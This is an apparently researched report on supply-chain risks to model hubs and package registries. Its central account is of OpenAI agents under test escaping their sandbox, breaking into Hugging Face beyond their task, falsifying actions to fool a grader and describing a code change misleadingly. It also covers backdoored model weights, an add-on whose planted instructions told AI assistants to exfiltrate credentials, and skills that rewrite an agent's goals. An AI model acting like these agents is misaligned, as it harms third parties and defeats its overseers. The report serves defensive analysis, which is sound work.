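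False alarms are also harmful. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that false alarms lead users to ignore the label.

### Harmful weights and data without hostile code

A model can do harm without containing any code. Suppose an attacker alters the speech recognition model in the hospital dictation program so that it writes the wrong dose whenever a doctor names a certain drug. The program would still load the model, send it sound and receive text as it should. ClamAV would find no known malware in the file, PickleScan would find no dangerous function, and ModelShield would detect no attempt to read private files or contact an unknown server.

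The tampering lies in the values of the weights, and no single number looks wrong. Comparing the file with the original would reveal a change, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights. To find the fault, the hospital would have to test the model's output, and it might never try the drug that triggers the error. Scanners such as Protect AI's can inspect a model's design and catch some hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into it, but they can't catch behaviour that lies only in the weights.

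Poisoned training data is even harder to trace. An attacker might publish a dataset of recordings in which a few transcripts are deliberately wrong. Each file would be valid and harmless to open, and the damage would appear only in models that other people train on the dataset. Removing the dataset from the hub would not repair those models, and few of their publishers would have disclosed that they used it.

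Researchers have shown that a tampered model can pass as normal on a hub. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered one fact in an open language model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the real publisher's name with one letter missing. It is not known whether anyone has used such a model against real users. The large scans of Hugging Face looked for hostile code and would not have detected one, so their results are not evidence that such attacks are rare.

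## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack began with a user account and an upload, as most attacks on Hugging Face do, but this one reached the company's own systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned that they had only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

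Most of the public account comes from the two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI made a short statement on 21 July and released a technical report on 26 August. The main outside source, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's report. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not pay them, and it could remove non-public information from what they wrote. The agreed questions covered how the agents behaved but not how far the intrusion went, so METR's work can't confirm either company's account of the damage.

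### Leaked tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 13 May needed a file missing from its task and searched for it on Hugging Face with a user's access token, which was already publicly exposed. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens. They used these to save a file to a repository, create a private dataset repository, and set up Spaces that fetched web pages for them. They also requested access to two gated benchmark datasets.

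The saved file is the earliest confirmed case of OpenAI's agents writing to an outside platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking these events to the July intrusion, which came from different research work. But the agents were exploiting the same weakness 46 days before they got into the hub's back end. A hub is unlikely to notice this kind of use because the tokens are valid. A team at OpenAI did notice in late May that an agent had reached the internet and exchanged messages with other agents without permission. The company's report mentions no warning to Hugging Face or the tokens' owners before July.

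### From one dataset to several clusters

In early July the agents escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens, all with permission to change files, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It posted the tokens to a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

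Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's viewer. Three minutes later, one of the servers returned secret settings, including credentials for the machines that run the company's live service. The credentials were on the message board within another half hour. At this stage the agents could only read information. About eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07 UTC, they first made a server run their own commands.

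More servers began running the agents' commands that evening. The agents took full control of the machine underlying one of these servers, and they used credentials from the servers to reach other clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. OpenAI estimates that they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 12 July they read private datasets and gathered more credentials, including some for databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They used a key to Hugging Face's private network to reach private source code, which they copied early on 13 July.

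Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That was about 58 hours after the first leak of secrets and 46 hours after the first command ran.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions in the attack from logs. The reconstruction starts on 9 July, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, because they first took over a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. The total therefore reflects the agents' persistence more than how much they obtained.

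### What the agents were looking for

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Most of the discussion on the message board came from agents that were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

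OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were trying to take test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags from public information. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would check whether they had obtained each flag through the intended flaw. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might show how the grader worked.

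OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, and the whole effort did not improve their scores. On either explanation, the agents picked Hugging Face for the private test material it might hold and had no use for the millions of people who download from it.

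METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model, with reduced safeguards.

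The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because the findings might help both them and the other agents. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

These findings are less certain than the exact figures make them look. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so its investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors and expect that others remain. They also found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' motives look better than they were.

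METR also found that most of the agents had stopped taking part before Hugging Face ended the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them ended at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. The much smaller group that remained had another day and a half inside Hugging Face's systems, during which it took some of the most serious steps in the attack, copying the source code and trying to change it.

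### What they reached

| Part of the hub | What the agents did | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset processing servers | Ran commands on 41 production servers | Full control of the underlying machine confirmed on at least one |
| Clusters | Gained administrator-level access to one and started a privileged program in another | Part of the administrator-level access was for viewing only |
| Private datasets | Read rows and downloaded archives, and copied some of this into public repositories | Hugging Face described a "limited set" of internal datasets |
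| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to private code | The draft closed without a merge or release |
| Company credentials | Took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, messaging and the private network, and dozens of keys for outside services | Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected ones |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Wrote to some public dataset repositories | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
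| Published packages and container images | No change reported | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean |

This list is longer than the one Hugging Face gave at first, which made the intrusion look much milder. On 16 July Hugging Face mentioned only the internal datasets and "several credentials used by our services", and said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. OpenAI's report of 26 August also describes the four code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file that an agent downloaded from a user's account.

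One GPT-5.6 Sol agent also copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another agent encrypted a private archive of test material and placed it in a public dataset repository.

OpenAI's report does not describe any bulk theft of users' access tokens from Hugging Face's systems, which would have made the breach much more damaging. The only user tokens it mentions are ones people had left exposed in public.

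### What the finding of no tampering rests on

In its disclosure, Hugging Face reported that it had verified that its own published packages and container images were clean. Its finding on public models, datasets and Spaces was less firm. It had "found no evidence of tampering", which doesn't rule out tampering that its search missed.

Hugging Face published the result of that search three days after the last recorded action, before it knew who the attacker was. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which was presumably its main evidence, but it did not describe how it had checked the public repositories. Changes made by ordinary upload would show up as commits, but ruling out changes made directly in storage would require comparing the stored files with digests from before the intrusion.

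Evidence from the attacking side has since made the finding more credible. The victim of a break-in normally has only its own logs, but in this case OpenAI had records of the agents' commands, messages and reasoning. Its report includes many details that embarrass the company, but no case of an agent altering a public model. However, METR estimates that its transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small experiments in fooling the automated grader.

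The finding should also be read narrowly, because the agents did change things on the public side of the hub. They used public dataset repositories to pass instructions to the servers they controlled and to store what they took. Hugging Face evidently does not count this as tampering with content that its users rely on. That seems reasonable for repositories the agents created, but less so for any that belonged to people whose tokens they were using. OpenAI's report leaves the ownership of some of the repositories unclear.

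The agents came close to files that other people download. The 14 leaked tokens alone would have let them replace models published by the accounts the tokens belonged to.

To change everyone else's files, the agents would have needed control over the hub's storage or its software, and they made partial progress toward both. They used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge tokens that the company's services accepted. One token let them read from the internal storage service. OpenAI's report does not establish whether they could also have changed files there.

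On 13 July an agent altered a private source-code repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to a project's main code. The pull request set off an automated process that ran a small piece of the agent's code and sent a signal to the outside. METR found that the agent had given the change a harmless-sounding but inaccurate description. The draft was then closed without being merged, released or deployed to the live service. OpenAI doesn't say who closed it or whether a reviewer had noticed a problem, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard worked or the agent gave up.

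The agents were trying to learn about the grader, and replacing a stranger's model would not have helped. That probably protected public files at least as much as the hub's defences did. The agents did swap a file inside OpenAI's own network, where doing so could have helped with the test. They got their own container image stored under a trusted name in the company's internal copy of outside software. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems later ran it.

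An intruder who wanted to spread malicious models would have had good reason to spend those 58 hours differently. The evidence does not show that such an intruder would have succeeded, but the lack of damage to public files in July is weak evidence that the hub could have prevented such damage.

### How long each company took to notice

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July places the detection "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. The agents had therefore been inside for most of a weekend. Hugging Face's list of repairs includes getting serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

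| Date | Event | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An OpenAI agent uses an exposed Hugging Face token | |
| 26 May | Other agents use exposed tokens to write to the hub | 13 days |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run commands on them | 46 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 days |
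| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 3 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 1 day |
| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible | 1 day |

On 19 July, eight days after the compromise began, OpenAI's monitoring alerted it to unusual use of credentials on its own research systems, which agents were by then attacking. The alert did not concern Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

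The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI from those clues by itself, but it is hard to say how soon.

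OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and using the message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought down the package service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began four days later.

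OpenAI says the people leading the response on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, even though another team had observed some of it in May. It accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Hugging Face had no warning but stopped the intrusion about two days after the first command ran.

### Repairs at both companies

Hugging Face closed the two routes by which a dataset could make its servers run code, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the affected credentials and tokens and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which programs may start in its clusters, which should make it harder for an intruder on one server to reach the rest. The company used AI agents to analyse the attack log. They ran on an open-weight model on its own machines, after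 commercial services had blocked the material. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It promised to contact any affected partners or customers directly, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to METR, Hugging Face also got Modal to shut the agents out of the application they had been using as a base.

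OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert and had blocked new ones by the next day. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, and it has locked the model's weights away. It reported the flaws in the package service to the vendor and accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models for defensive work.

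The longer-term changes mostly concern how OpenAI contains and monitors its models. High-risk code written by models must now run in isolated virtual machines without direct internet access. Automated monitors must read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors.

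OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. These controls apply only to OpenAI's own agents, but OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

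## What do capable agents change about the risk to hubs?

No human attacker was behind the July intrusion, but most warnings about AI and supply chains concern people who use a model to write malware or find flaws. Agents also choose and install software themselves, sometimes with nobody checking, and security teams use them to detect and investigate attacks. The evidence for these roles is uneven, and some of the best-known examples are weaker than they first appear.

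### AI in the hands of attackers

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published on 29 July 2026 and amended on 11 August, links attacks on four npm packages to one North Korean group with medium confidence. In three of the four cases, the group got in by deceiving a trusted maintainer. AWS also warns that attackers use generative AI to write malicious packages, but this warning is about attackers in general, and AWS doesn't report that the North Korean group used AI. The two points are easy to conflate, and MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* reported both in one story.

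According to AWS, defenders used to catch many malicious packages by their broken language, thin documentation or code copied from older malware. A language model can write tidy code with convincing documentation and make every copy different, which leaves less to match for a scanner that looks for known patterns. Most scanners on Hugging Face work roughly this way. AWS, which sells a scanning service, does not say how many packages were written with AI.

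Other evidence also suggests that AI mostly makes existing attackers more productive. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that attackers were using AI to become more efficient, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*. AWS reports that in August 2025, attackers tried to scale up a package attack on the build tool Nx with generative AI.

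### How autonomous was the Trivy bot?

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) counts 16 proposed code changes, two issue reports and eight comments across nine repositories. The worst-hit project was Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies run automatically whenever they build software.

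Cohen (2026) calls it highly likely in the summary of *Hackerbot-Claw* that the bot operated autonomously, but concludes in the detailed assessment that a human operator was using a language model "as an execution layer". The evidence better supports the second conclusion. The bot was fast, once submitting a change 11 seconds after copying a project, but somebody appears to have started ten of the 69 runs of the account's own automation by hand, in four distinct working sessions. Thirty-two minutes after the theft of a Trivy token, the account also began updating its public activity log less often, which looks like a person trying to attract less attention. The model probably wrote and submitted the attacks while a person chose the targets and methods.

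Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* found that a throwaway account, not the bot, had probably stolen the token that mattered, about five hours before the bot's campaign began. A Trivy maintainer believes the same attacker ran both accounts. Boost Security calls the method effective but not innovative, and its automated scanner had spotted the underlying mistake in Trivy's setup three months earlier.

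The most serious damage came in March. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company, which owns Trivy, replaced its credentials after the February theft but missed some. On 19 March an attacker used the remaining ones to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which led to the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used AI library. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a known hacking group, though Aqua Security notes that this could be a false trail. Its account of the March attack doesn't mention AI.

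The Trivy case shows that one person with a language model can attack many projects within days, but it is poor evidence that an agent can carry out a major supply chain attack alone.

In a more unusual part of the February campaign, the attacker published a malicious code editor add-on under Aqua Security's name. The add-on instructed any AI coding assistants on the developer's computer to gather passwords and tokens and send them out. Cohen found no confirmed victims.

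### Agents that choose their own add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and messages. Users extend it with skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks. The agent reads a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when they seem useful. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has the same access as the agent, so a malicious skill can read the owner's email if the agent can.

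The main marketplace for these skills, ClawHub, had weak entry checks early in 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a publisher needed only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the site around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones. A researcher checked each finding. All but six seemed to belong to one campaign, which offered fake products such as cryptocurrency trackers and video tools. The instructions for these skills included a step to install a "prerequisite" that was malware.

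Later counts used different methods. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security company Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used ClawHub's own verdicts, which come from a language model. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered a different marketplace and counted only skills whose harmful behaviour its researchers had verified.

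| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | A person checked each one |
| Antiy, by 5 February | Not stated | At least 1,184 | Traced to twelve accounts |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (about 8%) | Continued scanning |
| *Technical Report* | An old copy of ClawHub | 76 | Confirmed by hand, including republished copies |
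| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) | Automated verdict |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 25,187 on skills.rest | 21 (0.1%) | Harmful behaviour verified |

ClawHub probably became cleaner between February and May, but the table can't show by how much, because the May snapshot contains only skills that were still public and not those ClawHub had already removed. Antiy's total is also higher than the one Koi reported eleven days later, perhaps because the two companies treated removed or republished copies differently.

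Much larger figures also circulate, but most count warnings. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that ClawHub's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills. The study took 2,887 flagged cases from several sources and compared each skill with the GitHub project it came from. Only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that deletes files, for example, is less alarming inside a project for cleaning up disks. The comparison needs a GitHub project, though, so it is less informative about skills that attackers upload straight to ClawHub.

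Scanners for skills also often give different results. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners and found that 81.9% of flagged skills had a warning from only one. A scanner that checked for risky instructions and excessive permissions caught 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while a collection of ordinary antivirus engines caught 150.

None of these studies measured how often an agent installed a malicious skill without human supervision. The fake prerequisites could fool a person reading the instructions as easily as an agent following them. AWS describes a danger more specific to AI: attackers register package names that coding assistants have invented. A developer or agent that follows the assistant's advice then installs malware without mistyping anything. AWS calls the technique "emerging" and does not say how many victims there have been.

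The same concern applies to models, because an agent that picks one by its download count relies on a number that attackers can inflate, as they did on ClawHub. But an agent could also be more careful than a person. If instructed to, it can pin every download and check every digest, which a person might find too tedious.

### Agents on defence

Hugging Face used AI to spot the July intrusion and to analyse the attack log. The agents that read the log reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from activity meant to distract investigators.

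Hamsen and colleagues describe a more precisely timed example at the monitoring company Datadog, whose AI reviewer raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw proposed a malicious change to one of the company's projects. That attack failed, but nobody had fixed the flaw when the bot tried again 18 minutes later, and it managed to run a command in Datadog's automated build system. The fast alert helped Datadog's staff understand the attack, but the build system's limited permissions kept the harm small by preventing the bot from altering the main code or reaching important secrets. Datadog merged a fix that afternoon.

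A defending agent can also become a target. Hackerbot-claw hid instructions in text that AI assistants would read, to try to make them obey. Claude recognised and ignored the attempts at Datadog and at another project. Hamsen and colleagues warn against relying on models to resist such attacks. They cite Anthropic's own estimate that an attacker who made 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, would have a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

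### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried commercial services, but they blocked its attack log because it was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the stolen credentials mentioned in the log to another company.

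OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out that the hosted models could do the work, but their providers could not verify who was asking. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, proposes that providers check that a log comes from the victim's own systems and then grant a narrow exception. Vetting security teams in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the intrusion, is simpler, but a company would have to enrol before it needed help.

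Supporters of open models can reasonably argue that defenders need a tool that no provider can switch off. The July attack made their case stronger than it first appeared, because one of the leading providers had built the agents behind it. Hugging Face hasn't named the services it tried, but a victim in its position could easily have sent its evidence to the company responsible. OpenMined notes reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could have removed the option Hugging Face used.

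Supporters of closed models could reply that attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, told a House hearing in June that open models trail the leading models by only a few months, according to Legis1. If so, safeguards on hosted models delay attackers for about that long.

Hugging Face initially suspected that the intruder was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Most of the agents actually ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so rules about who may access or download a model would not have stopped them. A less controversial recommendation is that defenders arrange access to a hosted model before an attack and keep an open one ready in case that access fails. Hugging Face recommends the second step, though its business depends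 on open models. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

### New weaknesses, or old ones exploited faster?

Cable told the same hearing that attackers "generally aren't exploiting new kinds of vulnerabilities" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Even Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws, was detecting a type of memory error that researchers first described in 1972.

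The July intrusion fits this description, since it relied on exposed credentials and poorly isolated servers, two problems that security engineers have known how to limit for years. The agents added to the risk because there were many of them and they kept trying.

Skills mostly show the same pattern. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar supply chain attacks in a new setting. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that an attacker could have taken over through abandoned GitHub repositories, a problem closely resembling that of abandoned names on Hugging Face. But two skills in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, and another used the agent itself to stay active on the machine. These attacks are newer because ordinary text can now change what a program does. An antivirus engine that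 looks for hostile code may not flag such text.

Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. Cable said that, as of June, developers had fixed only about 90 (6%) of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. Some of the reports were probably recent, and the figure doesn't indicate how many of the remaining flaws an attacker could use. Cable's company sells tools for preventing such flaws, but the figure comes from Anthropic's data. Any hub depends on a great deal of open-source software, often maintained by volunteers, and an attacker's agent may find the same flaws before those volunteers have worked through the reports.

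AI is also adding new flaws. Cable said that in Corridor's data, 13% of the code changes made by agents contained vulnerabilities, and that GitHub had reported 14 times as much committed code in 2026 as in 2025. But he also said that giving an agent the right security guidance at the planning stage cut vulnerabilities by 60% among Corridor's customers.

For a hub, the most urgent change is therefore that it has less time to fix weaknesses. A badly isolated server was always a risk, but its owner could once hope that no skilled person would spend a weekend attacking it. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told the hearing that the models' hacking abilities were in line with forecasts made more than a year earlier, so hubs can't treat them as unforeseeable.

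### An intruder without a familiar motive

Security teams usually plan around a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and how they would try to get it. AWS's account of the North Korean group is a typical example. The group wants money, so it goes after a few very popular packages that give it access to thousands of companies at once. A defender who accepts this account knows which packages to protect first.

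That reasoning would have been little help in predicting the July attack, since a criminal would probably have paid little for records of how a test was graded. A thief would also normally have stopped after getting what he wanted, but many of the agents kept going after they had the correct answers. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, and neither does making an attack unprofitable if the agent isn't seeking profit.

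When an agent goes astray, its developer can shut it down, keep records of what it did and help the victim afterwards, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and that took OpenAI more than a week. All the public evidence of agents straying into a hub comes from one developer, so nobody knows how common such incidents are or what other agents might look for.

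The next agent's goal is hard to guess, so a hub can plan more reliably around what an intruder could reach from each system. The agents got into Hugging Face through the servers that prepare dataset previews, which might have ranked near the bottom if the company had listed its systems by their value to a thief.

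## What does the history of package registry compromises teach?

Package registries distribute reusable software much as hubs distribute models. A developer publishes a package, and other people's programs fetch it by name, often taking the newest version. AI developers depend most on PyPI, the registry for Python, and npm, the one for JavaScript. Attackers have targeted both for longer than they have targeted Hugging Face, so the registries' history is the best available guide to what goes wrong and which fixes work. It is a better guide to stolen accounts than to break-ins at the registries themselves, which have been rare.

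### From left-pad to ChainDrop

The most famous failure was caused by a package author, not an attacker. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over a package name and deleted more than 250 of his packages from npm in protest. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added spaces to the front of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, usually through some other package, and their builds failed until npm restored it about two hours later. npm's rules were at fault because they let one person delete code that other people's projects depended on.

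In 2018 the unpaid maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with around two million downloads a week, handed it over to a stranger who had offered to help. The new maintainer added a dependency that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. About two months passed before anyone noticed. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the attacker had the owner's permission to publish.

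GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, learned of the Shai-Hulud worm on 14 September 2025, according to *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* (Aleinikov, 2026). The worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, started from stolen maintainer accounts. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials and used any that allowed publishing to add itself to that person's packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages, and a second wave followed in November.

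Attackers then compromised two very popular packages within eight days. On 24 March 2026, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. On 31 March, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published malicious versions of axios, an npm library for web requests. Those versions stayed up for about three hours.

Antipov's *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud's source code became public on 12 May 2026, shortly after an attack on TanStack and other projects. By August, somebody had turned it into a new worm, ChainDrop. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traces the outbreak to 4 August, when attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package downloaded over 600 million times the month before.

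Counts of ChainDrop's spread differ. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, found 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) reports that another company, Aikido, found at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions. The two companies must have counted differently, since Aikido found more packages but fewer versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) puts the affected packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month, which reflects their normal popularity. Antipov warns against treating such totals as counts of infected computers, since one project often uses several of the packages.

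| Incident | Date | How it happened | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | March 2016 | The owner deleted the package | The registry's rules |
| event-stream | Autumn 2018 | The owner handed it to an attacker | The publisher |
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Attackers stole maintainer accounts, and the worm stole more | Publishers' accounts |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | An attacker stole a publishing token | The publisher's credentials |
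| axios | March 2026 | An attacker took over a maintainer's account | The publisher's account |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | Attackers stole maintainer credentials, and the worm stole more | Publishers' accounts |
| LiteLLM again | October 2026 | An attacker took over the release system | The publisher's build system |

No attacker in the table broke into a registry's own servers. The closest precedent for the July intrusion at Hugging Face is the January 2013 intrusion at RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Somebody uploaded a package that made the registry's server run commands and expose credentials. Volunteers then compared the stored packages with copies on mirrors to look for tampering.

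npm also had a near miss. In November 2021 GitHub disclosed that it had fixed a flaw through which an attacker could have published a new version of any package on the registry. It had found no evidence of abuse, but its records went back only to September 2020, and the flaw was older than that.

### LiteLLM in March: how many downloads, and over how long?

LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface, so the machines that run it tend to hold valuable keys. LiteLLM used Trivy, the compromised security scanner, in its build system, which let the attacker obtain a PyPI token and upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out, so a developer who checked only the source would have found nothing wrong.

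The most quoted figures come from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Willison (2026) credits the count to Daniel Hnyk, who searched PyPI's public download logs. He found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in the 46 minutes between 10:39 and 11:25 UTC, or about 1,022 a minute.

FutureSearch also looked up every PyPI package that lists LiteLLM as a dependency. Of the 2,337 it found, 283 (12%) had version limits that kept the malicious versions out. The other 2,054 (88%) did not:

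- 1,388 set only a minimum version.
- 383 set a maximum that was too high to help.
- 283 set no limit at all.

The people who maintain these packages have a reason to leave the version range open, so the 88% does not necessarily reflect carelessness. If two libraries each require a different exact version of LiteLLM, nobody can install both together. It is better to pin versions in the finished application, whose developer can keep a lock file listing the exact version and digest of everything it uses. A lock file made before the attack would have protected the application regardless of which versions its libraries allowed. The count of 2,054 packages therefore measures how many routes were open to the attack, not how many people were harmed. It also understates the number of routes, because FutureSearch did not trace packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly.

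PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a much longer window of 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads, or about 783 a minute. PyPI's figure deserves more trust because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the logs, and FutureSearch's own records support it. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), an engineer downloads the second malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine, and emails PyPI's security team. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 when counted from 10:39. The quarantine would then have come at about 13:11.

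LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds to the confusion by saying the packages were live for "about 40 minutes" while warning anyone who installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. Quarantine had already stopped new downloads.

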